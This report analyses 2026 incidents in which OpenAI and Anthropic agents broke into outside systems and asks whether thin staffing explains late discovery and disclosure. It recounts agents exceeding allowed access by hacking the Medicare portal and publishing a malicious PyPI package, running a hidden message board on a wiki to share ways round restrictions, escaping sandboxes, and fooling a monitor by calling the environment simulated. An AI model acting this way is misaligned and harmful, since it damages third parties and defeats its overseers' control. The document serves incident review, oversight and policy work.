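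### The 30-minute rule and round-the-clock cover

On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now requires a pause for the most severe alerts unless staff can show that the alarm is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

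OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff may then have another 30 minutes to decide. On 11 July the agents shared Hugging Face's passwords on their message board 29 minutes after uploading a malicious file. An hour's delay would have been too long to prevent that, but it would still have left more than ten hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In August OpenAI was building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

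Until such a system works reliably, the rule depends on people from the safety, security and research teams being available at any hour. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees if each is away eight weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, so the three teams need about 15 in total. Keeping two people from each team on duty, so that nobody has to make the decision alone at night, would take about 30.

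On-call cover from home is cheaper. With six people per team, each on call one week in six, 18 people could cover all three teams alongside their normal jobs. OpenAI probably uses something closer to this, since it refers to paging people. The arrangement works well if severe alerts are rare. But each team's on-call person would spend ten hours on twenty false pages in one day, at 30 minutes each, and OpenAI would then need proper shifts or a more accurate monitor.

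The people on call also need the right mix of security and alignment knowledge. On 27 June, staff were available, answered the alert and found its source. More staff with the same training and rules might well have given the same advice.

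## Who found the other incidents of 2026, and whether staffing explains the delays

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records and found more cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders, including Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, found further traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites. The table lists these incidents, along with one that OpenAI's monitors caught within minutes.

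| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Three other Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents use a German-language wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June | The wiki's moderators | Probably by 22 June | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
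| OpenAI agents try to hack three public data providers | 25 May to 21 June | OpenAI in one case, probably Transluce in the others | Mid-August in one case | 23 September, from Transluce |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | By 4 August | The institute | By 4 August | 4 August, from the institute |
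| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitor | Within 18 minutes | Later in September, from OpenAI |

Google has disclosed similar incidents too, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*.

### How Anthropic found its four cases

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations, and by the next day they had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

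In all three incidents, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a practice machine and retrieving hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

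Anthropic couldn't have relied on the victims to report these attacks, because the two organisations it reached first hadn't noticed anything. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only through its search in July.

The earliest of the three attacks happened in April, so it went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. At the time, Anthropic checked only a sample of runs from most evaluations, after they had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs contained these attacks. A random 1 percent sample would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewers could still have missed the attack.

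Anthropic's search of the transcripts missed a fourth case because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. They found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, an attack that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the disclosure to 9 September.

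Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. Hiring more people could not have made this search possible without AI, because reviewing the flagged transcripts at 15 minutes each would have taken one person 2.3 million hours, or about 1,100 years of full-time work.

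The right monitoring might have caught the attacks as they happened. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an early alert would usually have left someone time to intervene. Anthropic reports that its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But its new offline monitors, which scan transcripts afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The transcript would therefore not have reached human reviewers, even if the team had been larger.

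### The dates of the Medicare breach

The most detailed account of the Australian case is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Between 4 and 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

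Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Both dates are right, because it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco.

The time difference also affects the best-known figure about the case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. But OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. Counted in either time zone alone, the gap was 83 days.

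OpenAI says it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident and found the Australian activity in mid-August. Information Age reports that the company's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 of those 83 days to learn of the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia.

Services Australia added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed the agency's mailbox for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard four days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

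OpenAI still didn't have a complete account after the extra four weeks. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But in a later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, while still maintaining that it had not accessed individual patient records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

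Anthropic's experience supports Kwon, though fast disclosure also has drawbacks. Anthropic notified the victims of its first three incidents three days after identifying them, which let the victims start repairing their systems in July. It later had to add the case its search had missed, and it withdrew its early explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise.

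OpenAI's rules may have encouraged it to wait. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six initial reports and no mention of the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware notes that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came from faster ones. OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible even on the slow track, but the public can wait longest for the details of these incidents.

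### What outsiders found

On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, an old German-language wiki, into a message board. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by the agents. They were working on timed research questions and were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post on the wiki and used it to share answers and ways round their restrictions.

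People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade, so the agents' posts were easy to notice. Its moderators began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by posting directions to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI probably knew about this long before September. The researchers found that people linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki, and that the agents' activity then stopped abruptly. They inferred that employees had discovered the message board and shut the agents down. The timing makes this likely, though it doesn't show who at OpenAI knew or how much of the activity they understood. If the researchers are right, OpenAI kept the incident quiet for at least 74 days.

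OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported it. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain why nobody at OpenAI had a duty to publish, but the company could still have chosen to.

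Once the wiki was public, others quickly found more sites. Reuters reviewed the work of six sets of investigators, who all agreed that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. According to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, many investigators searched for text or usernames that also appeared on the wiki. OpenAI didn't explain why it had said nothing for months.

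Transluce found records of AI agents using urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses, to reach pages they couldn't open directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to hack data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts seem to have failed. The agents were looking for ordinary data and turned to hacking when simpler methods didn't work.

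The Transluce researchers link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents that used the wiki. They found good evidence of similar activity from 6 March and weaker evidence from November 2025. Some of the traffic was as recent as 16 September, weeks after OpenAI had extended its monitoring, but they don't firmly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A follow-up on 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports failed attacks on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. It found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information.

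Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had collected data between March and September, including the FBI's crime statistics site and the Mayo Clinic's site. Most of the data was public. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the startup had begun investigating only days before it published.

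Asymmetric found this activity quickly, which suggests that the search didn't need a large staff. The startup had the big advantage of already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for, but OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts and had apparently known about the wiki since June. The Medicare breach happened about three days before the wiki activity ended, and the agent responsible had first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which the wiki agents also targeted. A search in late June for what agents on similar tasks were doing elsewhere might therefore have uncovered the breach seven weeks earlier.

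### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, which suggested that the known cases were a small part of the total. Her sources were anonymous.

The figure covers any episode in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, setting up a message board or trying to get round a monitor. It includes failed attempts, and also tests that resemble red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

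Tests alone could produce a total as large as the Axios figure. Anthropic reported that in one set of adversarial tests, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The Axios figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of break-ins like the one at Medicare. Mills also doesn't say how many incidents belong to each company or how many investigators are working on them.

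The workload depends mostly on how many incidents need a proper investigation. Investigating 30,000 incidents at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or about 47 person-months. At a full day each, they would occupy 125 people for a year. Most failed escape attempts in a deliberate test probably need much less than a day, while a break-in at a government agency needs far more. Companies could handle the workload if software sorted the incidents well, but they would still need people to investigate the serious ones.

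### What the companies have said about their capacity

In late September Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that OpenAI's investigation was slow, writing that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. He said OpenAI was trying to balance transparency with the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and to work with the organisations affected. Altman was describing too much work for the time available, which is compatible with a shortage of investigators, but he didn't say that OpenAI had too few.

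Anthropic came closer to admitting a shortage when it described its backlog of faulty training environments, but it doesn't say that a lack of investigators delayed the discovery of the four break-ins by its models. The company thinks flawed training may have contributed to the models' behaviour, so the backlog may have made incidents more likely without making them harder to find.

Other complaints concern time or monitoring. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the breach complained about inadequate monitoring. More staff might have helped with both problems, but neither complaint was about a lack of staff.

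### Does a shortage of staff explain the late discoveries?

None of the late discoveries in the table is known to have begun with an alert waiting to be read, as we would expect if the companies had too few reviewers. Anthropic had no alert about its four break-ins, and it found three of them within two days of starting to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs and has not mentioned an earlier alert.

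A gap in monitoring fits these cases much better. Anthropic reviewed most evaluations only by sampling them afterward. OpenAI doesn't say whether a monitor covered the run that broke into the Medicare portal, but Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would add monitoring while training new models, which suggests the existing monitoring wasn't enough.

All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, Irregular. Either company could have checked the connection or read the network logs, but neither knew that the tests had internet access. Unclear ownership is also part of the explanation, because each company may have assumed that the other had closed the connection.

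Outside testing doesn't always lead to late discovery, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test and reported the model's unauthorised actions itself. Testers can notice an incident if they know the model is online and watch what it does.

Anthropic also missed basic precautions, such as checking for an open connection before each test. Mills reports that AI security researchers agree simple fixes would prevent some of what made the Hugging Face episode look so dangerous. Such fixes could plausibly prevent an open connection, but they are less likely to stop a model that discovers an unknown flaw in its sandbox.

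Staffing explains the outcome on 20 September even less. A person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because the automatic "kill switch" failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. More people on duty would not have made the switch work, though they might have stopped the run by hand sooner if they had realised at once that it had failed.

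The next table gives the explanation that best fits each case and what extra staff might have changed.

| Case | Explanation that fits best | What more staff might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Little live monitoring of a partner's tests, and an unchecked connection | Earlier checks and wider monitoring |
| The wiki | Quick discovery, slow disclosure | Very little |
| Medicare, until OpenAI knew | Probably a gap in monitoring | An earlier search of old runs |
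| Medicare, after OpenAI knew | Slow disclosure | Faster checking and notification |
| Attempts on data providers | A gap in monitoring, and perhaps slow disclosure | A faster review of old runs |
| The outside chatbot | A failed automatic stop | Perhaps an earlier manual stop |

The table has no explanation for the UK institute's test because no delay is known.

A shortage of staff is more plausible as a cause of slow disclosure. Software can search millions of transcripts overnight, but someone has to confirm what happened at each affected organisation, find the right person to contact and answer their questions. If that takes one employee a week for each of the 55 websites Asymmetric identified, five employees would need 11 weeks and 20 would need less than three.

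But even a small team can start with the most serious case. The Medicare breach should have been a top priority because it involved non-public government files. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August while it continued to investigate. It had announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of discovering it. That disclosure was easier because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but the contrast still suggests that the four-week wait had more to do with priorities and rules than with the number of investigators.

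Understaffing is an even weaker explanation for the wiki case. If OpenAI's employees stopped the agents in June, someone already knew about the problem, and a short email to the moderators would have taken minutes.

Staffing may still have mattered indirectly. A small security team that spends its days on urgent problems may never monitor a partner's tests or search old evaluations. Anthropic's first search took only two days, but someone needed the time and authority to start it. OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to make the search a priority.

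Anthropic's April reassignment is evidence against understaffing as an indirect cause of the delays, because the effort missed evaluations even with 150 extra engineers. The explanation is more plausible at OpenAI, because executives there put the test schedule ahead of the two employees' warnings. The companies could clarify whether understaffing contributed by publishing when someone first proposed monitoring these tests and what reason managers gave for not monitoring them.

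### The incidents nobody has found

Any conclusion about the causes depends on the known cases. If nobody at a company reads a real alert, the public won't hear of the incident unless a later search or an outsider finds it. A shortage of reviewers would produce this kind of incident, and the absence of such incidents from the table is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

Outsiders mostly find incidents that leave public traces. The wiki kept a history of its edits, and urlquery.net kept records of its scans. An agent that breaks into a private server and deletes nothing may leave no trace that an outsider can see. The known incidents are therefore likely to overrepresent clumsy attempts on public websites relative to successful break-ins.

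Companies that search their records and publish the results also look worse than those that do neither. Most of the known incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies looked for incidents, and OpenAI's agents had left messages that let outsiders identify them. Other developers' agents may behave similarly. A post by volunteers on 14 October, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get round registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark tests. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

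The record may also make companies look slower than they are. If a monitor catches an agent within a minute and staff stop it, there is little for the company to announce or journalists to report. Incidents discovered late are more likely to involve a victim and become news. The typical delay could therefore be shorter than the table suggests, even if every date is correct.

Incident counts are least reliable for recent months. If an incident takes three months to discover and another month to disclose, the public won't hear about a September incident until January. A drop in reported incidents for the autumn could mean that the new safeguards worked or that nobody had found the latest failures yet. OpenAI's review of its agents' testing goes back to November 2025, so it may also add older cases.

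Even a very large search leaves considerable uncertainty about how many incidents it missed. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents the company already knew about, but a method that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The true hit rate could also be lower for unfamiliar incidents, because Anthropic designed the scan after studying the known ones. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that did damage inside the company without going online.

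## Rules and proposals that would set minimum resources

Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose AI nor California's frontier AI law sets a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum safety budget. Such laws can require a company to have adequate resources, disclose what it does, or let outsiders check. Most existing duties concern disclosure.

### What the law requires

The most detailed duties are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted it. The chapter explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act for models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control.

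Companies that sign the code promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for these risks. The resources must include staff, money, information and computing power. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, so a company with 20 safety staff and one with 500 could both claim to comply. To prove that the smaller team was under-resourced, a regulator would probably have to find important work it had failed to do.

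The code is more specific about the teams that test models. They need "adequate staffing", enough computing power to repeat tests, and members with relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' experience in the field. They also need enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a company can argue that a particular test needs less. OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o in 2024, before the code existed.

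Reporting deadlines may put more pressure on companies to hire. Under the code, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send the EU's AI Office an initial report on the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A company with too few investigators will struggle to do this, and a missed deadline is easier to prove than inadequate staffing. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, though the code's deadline applies to reports to regulators and may not cover a breach in Australia.

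Companies don't have to follow the code. They can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls its approach "very light-touch". Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and govern internal use of their models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The law also provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law left them out (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations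 Under the First AI Safety Act*).

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote that two qualified people would always be on duty during a cyber test, it would have to staff its tests that way. A company that promises only "appropriate" staffing takes on much less legal risk, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, based on published frameworks and incident reports.

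| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have adequate resources | Yes, "appropriate" to the risk | No specific duty |
| Duty to disclose | Reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Public framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
| Duty to admit outsiders | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions | No required audit |
| Minimum staff or budget | None | None |

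The EU code makes exceptions for models no riskier than one already assessed, and for companies that search early for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any.

California can still act after an incident. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He also accused the company of having a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court may struggle to decide how much safety work was enough when no law states a minimum.

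### A fixed share of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2024, the year before the EU code.

A minimum for every company has an advantage over a voluntary promise because competitors can't gain by going below it. In the two-company race described earlier, a rule that kept both safety levels at 0.8 instead of 0.5 would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent and raise each company's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.40. But in that model a regulator can measure safety directly, while under a budget rule it would measure only spending.

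Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. If half of that went on research, a one-third quota would be about $2.8 billion for those six months. At $1 million per person per year, this would pay for nearly 5,700 people, more than Anthropic's workforce in September. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate, so the company would have to spend most of the money on computing power.

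A company could also meet much of the quota by relabelling work it already does. The table shows an invented company with a research budget of 100 units.

| Existing work | Units | Why the company might call it safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 5 | This is safety work on almost any definition |
| Security of research systems | 5 | It protects the model weights |
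| Monitoring of agents | 8 | It detects misbehaviour |
| Repair of faulty training tasks | 7 | Faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat |
| Training the model to follow instructions | 10 | A disobedient model can cause harm |
| Total | 35 | |

The company's reported safety share rises from 5 to 35 percent, although nobody has changed jobs and no new experiment has begun. A company could meet a staff quota in the same way. If a law required 5 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees to work on safety, Anthropic would need 265. Olson's count is 119, and Anthropic could make up the difference by reclassifying 146 engineers who already maintain training environments or monitors.

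A regulator could prevent some of this by listing which spending counts, or by requiring each category of spending to increase from the previous year, though requiring increases would favour companies that had spent little before. A requirement to reserve computing power might be easier to enforce, because a company's records should show which project used which chips, and an auditor could check a sample of the jobs. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent for its Superalignment team had no such check.

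Even if a company met a quota honestly, the money might not go where it was needed. When Anthropic made a large reassignment in April, for example, it still overlooked its partners' tests. A budget rule would therefore work best alongside specific duties, such as monitoring every test in which a model has tools.

### What nuclear regulators can count

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets minimum staffing for nuclear plants. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on site for every shift, each individually licensed. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. Filling the four posts around the clock takes about 20 employees, assuming five per post as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's on-call teams.

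This rule is enforceable because an inspector can count the licensed people in the building. An operator must pass a written examination and a practical test to get a licence, so the plant's owner can't qualify an engineer by changing a job title. The Commission also stations inspectors at the plants. If an owner breaks the rules, the Commission can fine the owner or order a shutdown.

AI companies have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's licensed operators. The EU code's qualifications for evaluators come closest, but the company judges whether its own staff meet them. There is also no agreed list of posts that a company must fill. A reactor is a much clearer unit for setting staff numbers than a company's AI activity. Anthropic, for example, has roughly 30,000 agents at work at any time, but an agent that can reach the internet needs much more supervision than one summarising a document.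 Frontier companies also don't need an operating licence that a regulator could withdraw.

A workable minimum for AI would probably cover particular posts rather than the whole safety staff. For example, a rule could require two qualified people to be on duty whenever a frontier model runs with tools and with its safeguards switched off. They would need the authority and the means to stop it within 15 minutes. That would take about ten employees. A regulator could check compliance by triggering a practice alarm at 5 am on a Sunday and timing the response. On 19 July, an alert came at about that time, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later.

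The rule would not prevent bad judgement. Operators were in the control room during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert but let the test continue. The Commission tightened requirements for both staffing and training after Three Mile Island, and an AI rule would also need to cover both.

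### Evaluators inside the companies

Until governments set minimum resources, outside evaluators could supply some of the missing capacity. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to give outsiders access comparable to an employee's, and Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

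Such access addresses a weakness of ordinary outside testing, which often begins shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it does such work, but the point is sound, since most of the agents involved used a model never meant for release.

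By December the companies had carried out their pledges to very different degrees.

| Evaluator and host | Size or length | What it examines | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the report |
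| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly resist control | Redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitors | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
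| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not disclosed | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If they think a redaction is unjustified, they can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

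OpenAI's programme is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because those models are the most likely to run with weak safeguards. It will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

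The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still satisfy the accord, whose terms are less demanding than the pledge. The first results will take time. Transluce planned to start in early December, so its six weeks would end in mid-January. Apollo's four months would run into March if it started when OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November.

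As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in their negotiations, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the sources' account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Without a legal right of access, evaluators have to negotiate their terms with the companies they examine.

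### Who pays for them

Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Together that is about $400 million a year, enough to pay for 400 specialists at $1 million each. Neither company has made a binding commitment to invest that amount, and the partnership was still at an early stage in October.

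Accenture's independence is also open to question. Anthropic will fund its work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot, but no other payment. This protects its independence better, but it means a nonprofit pays the salaries of people who check one of the world's richest startups.

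The number of independent evaluators will probably stay small without a separate source of money. Regulators could charge AI companies a fee and decide which evaluator each company gets. The companies would still pay, but they could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or drop a critical one.

### Whether outsiders add capacity

Six embedded evaluators are very few for Anthropic, about one for every 880 employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this small can't audit a frontier lab and would use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get bigger teams with decades of established practice.

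He is right about auditing a whole company, but small teams can still find important flaws. METR reports that its review with Redwood Research, which exposed flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, took one employee from each organisation three weeks. OpenAI's own staff could have done it, but outsiders are more likely to question assumptions that a system's designers take for granted.

Outsiders also use up staff time. Employees have to explain systems, approve access and check drafts for confidential information. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or the company formally confirms it, so staff must also handle requests for confirmation. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work.

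Suppose six evaluators each work 40 hours a week, supplying 240 hours in total. If each needs four hours of employees' time a week and redactions take another ten, the visit uses 34 hours of staff time a week. One full-time observer raises that to 74 hours, still far less than the evaluators supply. But if every evaluator has an observer, the total is 274 hours, more than the evaluators supply. Their independence may still justify the visit, but they would no longer relieve a shortage of staff.

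Outside evaluators also need time from particular employees. An evaluator who wants to know why a monitor missed an escape, for example, needs to talk to the engineer who built the monitor. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two outside evaluators who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and another of the three, Mikita Balesni, believe that OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes that it is retreating from outside assessment. Whichever account is correct, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

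Evaluators also come from the same small field as the companies' own safety staff. METR had 31 technical staff in the 2025 estimate, so a team of six would have been nearly a fifth of them. Evaluators can find a gap in monitoring, but the company's engineers have to close it, and evaluators are not on call to respond to alerts at night. Outside evaluation therefore works better as a check on the permanent teams than as a replacement for them.

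Outside evaluators could also help establish whether safety and security teams are large enough. The subjects OpenAI has announced for its four evaluators don't include staffing, budgets or on-call records. METR could cover these at Anthropic, because it can report on the company's practices as well as its models. It could publish how many people review alerts, how long serious alerts wait for review and which planned tests staff didn't finish before a release.
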